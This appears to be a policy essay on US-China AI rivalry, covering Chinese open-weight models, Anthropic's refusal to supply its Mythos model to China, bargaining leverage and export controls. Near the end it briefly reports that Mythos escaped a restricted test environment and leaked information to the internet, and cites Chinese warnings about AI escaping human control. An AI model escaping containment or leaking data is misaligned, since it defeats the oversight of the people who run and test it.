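| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Chinese open models' share of use in a study by OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models | Rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% | Kotasthane and colleagues |
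| August 2025 | Total downloads on Hugging Face | Chinese models overtook American ones | Luong |
| November to December 2025 | Ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face | Seven were Chinese | Luong |
| End of 2025 | Models that developers had built from Qwen | Over 100,000 | Luong |
| August 2026 | Models that developers had built from Qwen | Over 200,000 | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Total Qwen downloads | About one billion | Kotasthane and colleagues |

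One company can download the same model many times, so a billion downloads doesn't mean a billion users. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance tool for captioning videos, not a chatbot. But serious organisations do build on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that without models this popular, few governments would pay attention to China's ideas about governing AI.

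Openness may also hurt the American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI fund research partly by charging for access to their best models, and a free model that is good enough for most jobs limits what they can charge. Kotasthane and colleagues list weakening these companies among China's possible motives, but acknowledge that businesses still pay a premium for the latest American models.

Chinese executives have given commercial reasons for openness. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said in March 2024 that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", and that it was what laggards might do. His company later published its own weights. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has said that Chinese companies share because they can't win with closed models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk that Zhipu had to be open to get into the American market because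 Americans wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company's servers.

Liang is the main exception. He told investors that openness was DeepSeek's original intention and that history would abandon any company that tried to keep the benefits of AI to itself. He may well mean it, but he added that openness was good for business.

These statements are good evidence of what the companies want, but weaker evidence of what the government wants. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and they suggest that Beijing decided to back openness more strongly after seeing how well the world received the model. Beijing also doesn't require companies to be open. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its strongest Qwen models, apparently for commercial reasons. In the most believable version of this explanation,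 Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish weights, and the government found the results useful.

### Openness as protection from foreign control

Distrust of systems controlled by foreigners may also explain both Beijing's support for open weights and its fear of Mythos. Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar in Beijing, told a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026 that open weights were digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that a country that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't examine the system, and may lose the service at any time.

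Suppose China's finance ministry wanted an AI model to check draft budgets, and Anthropic were willing to sell it one. Every draft would go to Anthropic's servers and perhaps, as Wu Xinbo of Fudan University fears, on to the US government. The ministry's staff could test the model by asking it questions, but they couldn't examine the weights and might not know if Anthropic changed something. Anthropic could also end the service, and so could the US government, as the June export order showed.

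The ministry could buy a closed Chinese model instead, such as ByteDance's Doubao. The drafts would leave the ministry but stay in China. Its staff couldn't inspect the weights, but Chinese regulators could order ByteDance to show them. Zhang and Xu accept that a domestic closed model solves the problems of data and oversight, but say the supplier could still cut the ministry off. That risk seems exaggerated. ByteDance might go bankrupt or drop the product, but if it deliberately cut off the finance ministry, it would have to answer to the Chinese government.

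If the ministry downloads the weights of Qwen, it can run the model on its own computers with no connection to the internet, so the drafts never leave the building. Staff can test the model as much as they like and train it further on secret documents, and nobody outside can switch it off. But the most capable models may need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster. Staff also can't tell how the model will behave just by inspecting its billions of weights. And the copy will slowly go out of date unless someone keeps publishing new ones.

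The ministry is safest with its own copy of the model, but it doesn't need everyone else to have one. Alibaba could install Qwen on the ministry's computers under a private contract, without publishing the weights, and the ministry would be just as well protected. So concern for China's own sovereignty explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights of the models they use, but not why it is happy for Brazil to have them too.

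The argument is more convincing from Brazil's side. A closed Chinese model would be as foreign to Brazil's finance ministry as a closed American one, and the ministry can avoid depending on either by downloading an open model's weights. It would still have to test what it downloaded. Luong cites an American government finding that DeepSeek's open models were more exposed to cyber risks than comparable American models, and warns that Chinese models may censor some topics. But the ministry could run those tests itself and stop using the model when it chose.

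Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled companies for a similar reason. Each side thinks that the other's companies can't refuse their own government.

Some Chinese engineers make this argument more angrily. On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, published a blog post about the future of AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article by Irene Zhang (2026) for ChinaTalk, translates parts of it. Liu imagines two extreme futures. In one, which he calls communism, AI makes everyone much better off. In the other, which he names after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, a few technology companies control most of the resources and keep the best AI for a tiny minority, leaving everyone else with much weaker versions. He asks which future we would get if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever.

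He answers that the most advanced AI should go to everyone, openly and cheaply, and that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compares Anthropic getting such power to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang rightly calls the comparison abhorrent. But Chinese readers were overwhelmingly supportive, and outlets including the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down.

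Apart from the insult, Liu makes a serious argument about Mythos. He objects that when Anthropic chooses who may use its best model, it makes itself and those customers more powerful than everyone else, and nobody outside gets a say. Anthropic could answer that publishing the weights of Mythos would give the same hacking ability to criminals, who could remove any safeguards. Liu doesn't address that problem in the passages Zhang translates.

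Liu's view also differs somewhat from Beijing's. He objects to a small group controlling the best AI, which in principle would apply to ByteDance or the Communist Party as much as to Anthropic. He interrupts his description of the communist future to joke that the censors might block it. Xi, by contrast, wants AI to stay under human control, which in China ultimately means the party's control, as Chatham House points out. Liu also wrote his post six weeks after Bloomberg's report, so it isn't evidence of what worried officials in August. But it shows that people who build China's open models can sincerely see openness as a defence against companies like Anthropic.

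Bloomberg's sources said that officials questioned why Anthropic was refusing China access for normal purposes, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A government that distrusts foreign closed models shouldn't want to use one for everyday work, since it would face all the risks that Zhang and Xu describe. It could sensibly want Mythos for a narrower job, such as searching for flaws in open-source software that Chinese banks and hospitals use. That code is already public, so sending it to Anthropic would reveal little. But Bloomberg's sources didn't say whether the officials had this in mind.

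### Is there a contradiction?

The Next Web never spelled out the inconsistency it saw. To get from its two facts to a contradiction, it needs something like this argument:

1. China tells the world that AI should be open.
2. Chinese officials fear Mythos, which is closed.
3. A government that believes in open AI has no reason to fear a closed model.
4. So either the officials don't believe what China says, or China's position makes no sense.

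China tells the world that AI should be open, but with conditions. Xi asked countries to "encourage" open source and, in the same speech, to guard against misuse and loss of control. He didn't call on every developer to publish every model, and China allows its companies to keep some of their models closed.

If Bloomberg's anonymous sources are right, some Chinese officials seem to fear the harm Mythos could do to China, which is a separate matter from whether its weights are public. If Anthropic published the weights, these officials would probably be more frightened in one way, because every criminal group with enough computing power could use the model. But they might also be relieved that Chinese defenders could use it too.

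The argument fails because a government that believes in open AI can still have reason to fear a closed model. Beijing can think that open models are good for its companies and its friends abroad, and also worry that an American agency might use Mythos to break into Chinese power stations. Its fear may even make openness look better, since Mythos is a powerful system that a foreign company controls and China can't examine.

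The Next Web might instead have meant that China's fear shows open models to be inferior, because China would have its own Mythos by now if open development worked as well as Beijing suggests. There is some support for this, since a closed American company built such a model first and Liang told his own investors that DeepSeek was at least a year behind. But Beijing recommends open models as cheap, shareable and independent of any foreign supplier, and it can be right about all of that even if the best model in the world is closed.

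A better objection is that grain and missiles are different things, while a single AI model can be both useful and dangerous. The skill that lets Mythos find and repair flaws in a bank's software also lets it attack the bank. As Chinese models improve, the same published weights will help both Brazilian start-ups and people who want to attack China. Beijing can't avoid this problem forever by promoting open models and fearing closed ones like Mythos.

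China's support for open AI and its fear of Mythos are consistent for now because China's published models are weaker than America's best. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changed little for Chinese security. Most people lack the computing power to use the strongest models at a threatening scale, the engineer said, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. Webster similarly argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of powerful models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 but didn't, so officials evidently considered the risk acceptable.

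Beijing would contradict Xi's call not to overstretch national security in AI if it stopped foreigners from downloading ordinary Chinese models for vague security reasons. The Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. A ban on only the most dangerous models would be easier to defend, because Xi objected only to stretching the idea of national security too far.

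Beijing would also contradict itself if it promoted openness to WAICO's members as protection against being cut off, then used their dependence on Chinese technology to threaten them. It would also be hypocritical if officials told other countries that powerful open models were harmless while privately planning to keep China's own models closed because of the danger. Xi's speech contains no such assurance. He warned about the risks publicly, a little over two weeks before Bloomberg reported the officials' private worries.

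The Next Web's claim is easier to defend if it means only that the situation is embarrassing. China presents itself as a leader that shares AI with the world, yet some of its officials want access to a model that an American company won't share. That weakens China's image as a country that no longer needs American technology. But it doesn't contradict China's support for open AI, and Beijing could use the same facts to support its case by telling Brazil or Indonesia that this is how Americans treat countries that depend on them.

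### Where the two explanations overlap

Cheung and Wang use both explanations in the same article and see no conflict between them. They describe open weights as a way around American chip controls and as a protection for Chinese sovereignty. The two explanations overlap most clearly with chips. When DeepSeek adapts its models to Huawei's hardware, it helps a Chinese company sell more chips and makes China less vulnerable the next time Washington tightens its export rules. Luong likewise describes a government that wants as many people as possible to use AI while relying as little as possible on foreign suppliers.

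Both explanations involve self-interest, since a government that wants to protect itself from foreign control is also pursuing its own interests. The principled position would be that every country deserves this protection, including from China. An essay in the magazine Beijing Cultural Review comes closer to that kind of language. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* explains that the essay contrasts DeepSeek with an AI industry long dominated by American monopolies. But the newsletter that published Lu's analysis warned that some of the essay's comparisons were too crude, and Chinese intellectuals don't set government policy.

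China's actions so far fit both explanations, because publishing weights has brought Chinese companies customers and given other countries more independence. It would be easier to tell which is right if publishing the best models began to harm China, for example by reducing sales or weakening security. A government that valued openness only for its benefits would then stop publishing them. A government that cared only about its own sovereignty could also stop, as long as its ministries kept their copies. Only a government that also cared about the independence of other countries, such as Brazil, would have a reason to continue.

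## Does withholding a model give leverage?

Keeping Mythos from China can serve two purposes, denial and bargaining leverage. Denial succeeds as long as China goes without the model, whatever Beijing does in response. Leverage is the power to win a concession by offering to supply the model or threatening to keep withholding it. The two purposes conflict because denial requires never selling the model to China, while leverage requires being willing to sell it in return for a concession, since otherwise Beijing gains nothing by giving way.

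The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how both denial and leverage can work in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can use it against other countries. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad. In 2012, under American pressure and European Union rules, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. This denial made it harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. It also created leverage, because Iran wanted to get back in. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

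Withholding Mythos gives less leverage than cutting off access to SWIFT. A payment network is useful because nearly every bank belongs to it, so Iran couldn't replace SWIFT by building a copy that nobody else used. A model that finds software flaws works just as well with only one user, so if Alibaba builds one as good as Mythos, China won't need anyone else to adopt it.

Farrell and Newman also point out that whoever controls a hub can monitor what passes through it. Anthropic gives up that advantage by refusing China access to Mythos, and American intelligence agencies might well prefer that it allowed access. If a Chinese bank checked its payment software with Mythos, Anthropic could see the code and the flaws the model found in it.

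For the refusal to give anyone bargaining leverage over China, four things have to be true:

1. China wants access to Mythos.
2. China has no adequate substitute.
3. China believes it would get access if it made a concession, and wouldn't otherwise.
4. Someone is able to make that offer and carry it out.

### Testing Mythos against the four conditions

China seems to want Mythos, at least for some tasks, judging by the complaints about being excluded. But access wouldn't remove China's fear of an American attack.

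Beijing may also want chips more than access to Mythos. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that when the US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI safety in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US policy on Chinese AI at the White House under President Biden, so he is partisan but was well placed to know what happened.

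China has partial substitutes for Mythos. Its engineers can probably get unauthorized access to Fable, and its own models can already do some of the same work. China also gets some benefit from Mythos without using it. When Mythos finds a flaw in Firefox and Mozilla repairs it, users in China can install the update too, but software made only by Chinese companies doesn't get this benefit.

Beijing has little reason to believe a concession would get it access. Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled companies because the Chinese government can give them orders, and no trade deal would change that. McGuire wants Washington to tell China plainly that talks on AI safety won't cover export controls. Even a signed deal would leave China relying on a supplier that cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked.

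It is also unclear who could make the offer. The White House can object when Anthropic wants to supply a customer, but it has no obvious way to make Anthropic supply a bank in Beijing. Anthropic could choose to supply the bank, but it can't promise China chips or lower tariffs. Anthropic does want Chinese labs to stop distilling its models, and Beijing might be able to make them stop. But in return Anthropic would be giving its best model to a country whose companies it accuses of copying its other models. Chips are simpler to offer because Nvidia wants to sell them and needs a licence, which Washington can grant.

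The June export order gave Washington leverage because all four conditions held. Anthropic badly wanted its models back on the market, and only the Commerce Department could lift the order. Lutnick had the power to do so, and Anthropic had good reason to think he would if it met his demands. Anthropic made its promises on security, so Washington did win concessions by withholding Mythos, but they came from Anthropic.

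### What an offer would be worth

A seller's offer also loses value over time. Suppose that access to Mythos is worth v to China each month, and that a Chinese lab will match the model six months after its release. An offer of access from the first day is worth 6v. An offer made t months after release is worth (6 − t)v, because it covers only the remaining months.

| Months since release | Value if China takes 6 months to match the model | Value if China takes 18 months |
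|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6v | 18v |
| 2 | 4v | 16v |
| 4 | 2v | 14v |
| 6 | nothing | 12v |

If v is $10 million, four months of talks reduce the offer's value from $60 million to $20 million. On the same assumptions, an offer of April's Mythos Preview would have been worth about half a month's access by the time Xi met Trump on 24 September. Tripling the lead from six months to 18 triples the value of an immediate offer, but after four months of talks the offer is worth seven times what it would be with a six-month lead.

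The simple version assumes Anthropic stops improving its models, but Anthropic has kept improving them. Suppose Anthropic releases a better model every three months and China matches each one six months after its release. Access to the newest model is then worth 6v on the day it comes out and falls towards 3v until the next release brings it back to 6v, so it never reaches zero while Anthropic keeps its lead.

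China would then want a subscription more than a single model, and a subscription is harder to trade. Anthropic could cancel it at any time, so Beijing would be foolish to give up anything permanent in return. It might, for example, agree to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory for as long as the service continued. Selling would also shorten the lead. If Chinese labs learned enough from Mythos's answers to catch up in four months instead of six, each later model would be worth 4v at most.

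These sums are the most China would give for the model, and don't include what the United States would lose by supplying it. Unlike reconnecting Iran's banks, supplying Mythos would give the other country a potential weapon. The same capabilities make Mythos useful and dangerous, so a better model would fetch a higher price and do more harm once sold. Washington would need a concession that it valued highly and that Beijing didn't much mind making.

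### The case for withholding

Anthropic's own argument is mostly about denying China access to technology. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, starts from the claim that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but not enough chips. Huawei was on course to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper says Chinese labs keep up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models.

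In the paper, Anthropic asks Washington to close those routes to chips, punish and deter distillation, and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington acts. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for an advance like Mythos Preview.

Each month that China is denied Mythos gives defenders another month to fix security bugs. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many in April as in an average month of 2025. The paper also describes a hypothetical reverse case, in which a Chinese lab builds such a model first and the Communist Party uses it to get further into American infrastructure. Neither point depends on Beijing agreeing to anything.

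In the paper's optimistic scenario, the American lead gives Washington "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper doesn't explain what Washington would offer or threaten. It also says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, but gives too little evidence for this. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's policy writing to religious dogma, saying that Anthropic never questions its beliefs or considers contrary evidence. That criticism is fair enough for the paper's argument that a lead would help secure China's cooperation, though not for its figures on chips.

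In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for wanting a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that companies must slow down so safety work can keep pace. He proposes first putting outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then getting companies in democracies to coordinate, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments.

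According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. A company six months ahead can spend six extra months on testing, and one 18 months ahead can spend 18. So he wants to block chip sales and restrict remote access to foreign data centres, which he expects to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (Global Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

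Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, told the Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. China's Commerce Ministry said that Amodei's essay proved the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The charge of contradiction goes too far, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while competing fiercely. But Amodei needs China to accept limits that he describes as protecting an American lead, and it's hard to see why China would want to agree to them.

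Other Chinese critics said Anthropic was protecting its business. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* pointed to Anthropic's high prices and accused it of using political power against cheaper rivals. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a good reason to check its figures but doesn't make them wrong. McGuire, who doesn't run an AI company, recommends much the same chip controls.

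### Leverage without selling access

McGuire also better explains how a lead might become leverage. Before the May summit between Trump and Xi, he saw three options for Washington: loosen chip controls and hope that China behaved well, wait for a disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing, or use "maximum pressure". He favored the last, and estimated that much tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

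McGuire argues that Beijing would welcome talks that put even modest limits on American models if it saw a wide and growing gap with them and thought they gravely threatened its security. It would also be more likely to keep to a deal, for fear that the US would use its better models to catch it cheating. In such a deal, Washington would promise to limit how it builds or uses models like Mythos, rather than offer Mythos itself.

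Offering American restraint meets most of the conditions for leverage better than offering access does. It more directly addresses the officials' fear, described by Bloomberg's sources, that Mythos would be used as a weapon. China also can't replace American restraint by building its own model, as it could with access. Washington is able to make the offer because it can regulate American companies and give orders to its own agencies. But Chinese officials would have to trust that the National Security Agency wasn't secretly using a model it had promised to limit, and neither side has a good way to verify that.

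McGuire returned to the subject in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on the day of the September summit. The paper compares an AI deal with the Cold War treaties on nuclear weapons. His most helpful precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned a class of land-based missiles. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 of them to the United States' 846 because its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that the country couldn't afford to go on competing. McGuire wants Beijing to reach a similar conclusion about AI.

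The rest of McGuire's history supports his case less well, because he notes that nearly every other treaty limiting strategic weapons came when the two sides were about equal, and left them about equal. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research group, argues the opposite of McGuire, that the closer a military race is, the more sense a truce makes. If both countries get powerful AI at around the same time, neither has to fear what the other will do with a head start. McGuire answers that the United States would have to help China catch up and then trust it, which he calls a gamble with American security. He has a point, but his own plan is a gamble too. Gorbachev gave up after decades of economic trouble, and a country that is 18 months behind in a young industry may respond by spending more.

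Worse, withholding a model might provoke a conflict. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that the American approach could start a conflict and wreck efforts to agree on AI safety. McGuire would presumably reply that a China close to parity is also dangerous. Nobody has tested either claim on a technology like this one.

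Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) that progress doesn't have to wait until China is desperate. He says the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other, because a model that helps terrorists endangers both, wherever a company develops it. Amodei has said something similar about biological weapons. Washington may therefore not need leverage to cooperate with China on risks that frighten both governments.

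### Whether refusal speeds up Chinese substitutes

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own technology sooner. In the illustration, withholding would shorten the six months. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national investment fund, and that its chipmakers still can't catch up. The paper also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

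The argument about substitutes is weaker for models than for chips. A Chinese phone company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, so a ban brings Huawei new customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot were already trying to build the best models they could, and would hardly have slowed down if Anthropic had sold Mythos to Chinese banks. Selling it might even have helped them by giving them better outputs to copy. The refusal is more likely to have sent more money into Chinese security tools than to have changed how fast the whole industry moves.

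### How customers and allies reacted to the June order

Withholding can also frighten customers who weren't the target. Farrell and Newman warned that countries that fear a hub will look for ways around it, and the June export order gave many countries a reason to do so. By then, institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos.

Chinese labs took advantage at once. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that shares in the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, rose more than 30% on the first trading day after the order. Z.ai had just released an open model, GLM-5.2, so investors may have been reacting to that as much as to Anthropic's trouble. The company told its followers that advanced AI shouldn't belong to a few people or be subject to sudden withdrawal.

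The consultant Paul Triolo told Gordon that a government had never before ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore alternatives, including Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Chinese open models, until Washington explained its criteria. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint called the order "a great move for China", but also expected countries in the Middle East to try to build their own models. In Seoul, Sung Kim, founder of the start-up Upstage, said South Korea should become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences.

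So the unreliable supplier's customers had several alternatives, and Japan first considered another American company. These reactions also came within four days of the order, when people were saying what they might do, so they are poor evidence of what anyone did after Fable returned on 1 July.

The four most used models on OpenRouter were already all Chinese in the week before the order. Price is a simpler explanation for this than fear of a cut-off. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (units of text) of output, while Fable 5 cost $50.

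Still, the order hurt a policy that Anthropic had recommended a month earlier. In a May paper, the company asked Washington to get other countries to adopt American AI before they committed to China's. Indonesia's finance ministry, for example, has less reason to adopt American AI if an American official can cut off the service by letter. Washington could limit the damage by restricting only Chinese customers, as Anthropic already did. But after what happened to SK Telecom, other Asian companies with Chinese investments have reason to worry about losing access.

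### The open letter on open-weight models

In July the American debate turned to the opposite restriction, keeping Americans from using Chinese models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft and Meta were among the early signatories, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out.

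The letter warned that "premature restrictions" would push innovation offshore and leave the field to China, according to Froman and McGuire in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. It also argued that open models make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. If the last claim is right, keeping Mythos from a Chinese hospital makes the hospital less safe and does little to stop criminals.

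The signatories had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and that companies such as Replit, which builds products on other firms' models, want cheaper suppliers. OpenAI may have feared more government control over what it could release.

Anthropic was the only frontier American lab that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered in a post Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his, but said it wouldn't stop the people he worried about.

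His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trained secretly for the Chinese army. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse powerful models, and he thought open weights made this risk worse because developers can't monitor them or take them back. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban.

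Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His example was biology, where someone might use AI to make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

That example is persuasive about viruses but doesn't settle the question for software, where a developer can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Anthropic's experience suggests that the order of access matters. Firefox's developers benefited from Mythos because they got it before most attackers had anything similar. If everyone had received it on the same day, attackers could have started exploiting the flaws before anyone had repaired them. But Chinese hospitals also have to defend their systems, and under Anthropic's rules they never get access.

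McGuire wants to go further than Amodei. He would bar American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies and bar American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models, including open-weight ones, partly because he fears that these models will insert flaws into American software. He would also bar anyone from running Chinese models on American chips. This plan would probably alarm third countries even more than the June order did, because an Indonesian company, for example, could no longer run Qwen on rented Nvidia chips.

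### Who gains power at home

Withholding a model also gives more power to those who withhold it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases and export controls let a few companies and American agencies decide who may use the best AI. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told users whenever a safeguard had passed their request to a weaker model, unless the safeguard was meant to prevent distillation. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised and made those safeguards visible two days later.

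Amodei's plan for outside evaluators would address part of this complaint. Evaluators with employee-level access could report that Anthropic was breaking its safety promises or quietly weakening its answers. But they wouldn't give a refused customer a right of appeal, or stop a government from using safety rules to punish a company it disliked, which the Stimson Center suspects may have happened in June.

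The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Its main objection is that the restriction can't last. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and concludes that anyone will be able to download something like Mythos within a year. It therefore argues that governments should use that time to repair software faster and make systems harder to break into.

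Anthropic wants that as well, and set up Glasswing partly for that purpose. The two approaches complement each other, because denying access is worth little unless defenders use the months it gives them. In June the Trump administration ordered its agencies to prioritize cybersecurity. But it had also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American hospitals, power companies and local governments defend themselves.

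## How much of a threat is Mythos to China?

Chinese officials, executives and scholars have raised three worries about models like Mythos: American agencies might use them to attack Chinese systems, Chinese defenders lack a tool that others are using to repair their own systems, and advanced AI might escape human control, whoever builds it. Access to Mythos would ease only the second worry.

### What people in China have said publicly

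The most senior public warning about attacks came on 13 September 2026, six weeks after Bloomberg's report, when Chen Yixin published an article in the internet regulator's journal. Chen is China's minister of state security and runs its intelligence service and secret police. His article listed six risks of AI, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out in Chinese. Under cybersecurity, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which finding software flaws becomes an industrial process and AI is used to fight AI. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

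Chen named American companies but no attacking country. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China or mention China's own hacking. Mythos was only part of his list of threats, which began with deepfakes and AI-written political rumours. The list also included data leaks through foreign AI products, which is close to Wu Xinbo's concern in the Bloomberg report.

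Chen had been worried about American hacking for years. In an earlier article in the same journal, he wrote that China's biggest hidden risk was that its critical infrastructure was exposed to attack, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post. Seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos, Chen accused certain countries of using their head start to build "cyber hegemony", according to Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*.

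The complaint about defenders comes mostly from the security industry. On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a Global Times reporter that China faced a "second one-way transparency", according to *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾* (马, 2026). 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵* (2026) explains the phrase. Zhou said 360 had spent 20 years dealing with foreign hackers who hid in Chinese networks, where they could see without being seen. He said that if attackers now have AI that finds flaws in bulk, Chinese systems will look to them like a sieve. He concluded that China needed its own Mythos, to find and repair its flaws before anyone else found them. Zhou launched two security products in the same speech, so he had a commercial reason to make the threat sound severe. But the IDC analysts who complained in April about China's exclusion from Project Glasswing had made much the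 same argument, warning that Chinese systems would stay exposed for longer.

At the same conference, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at the industry ministry, spoke about losing control of AI agents, which make decisions and act on them without waiting for instructions. He said the danger had grown from technical faults to decisions that nobody controls, and that one failure could spread quickly across networks and industries.

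Officials have given this worry more weight each year. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China's AI safety framework of 2024 had little on it and the 2025 version had more. People involved in the 2025 version told him that they had put such risks on the agenda but didn't yet know what they thought about them. The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a third version, which is guidance without legal force. Martin says it identifies "loss of control" as a core risk.

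In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*.

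There is some reason for this worry. ChinaTalk reported in its April article on the launch that Mythos had escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. But a Chinese model could do the same, and whether Mythos is available in China makes little difference to that risk.

China's fear was less private than The Next Web suggested. By August, Zhou and Zhao had joined the IDC analysts in speaking openly, though none of them was a serving official. Bloomberg reported that some serving officials shared the fear, and in September a minister said so in an article under his own name, which The Next Web itself covered in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). Officials disagreed, at least in the spring. Sheehan had heard in May that some played Mythos down as just another cyber problem, while others seemed shaken by it.

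### What tests show about its hacking ability

Most of the alarm comes from Anthropic's April 2026 account of the model. According to the summary in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, without human help. One flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video, for 16 years. Anthropic chose these examples itself, so independent tests are more useful for judging the size of the advance.

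The British government's AI Security Institute ran two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

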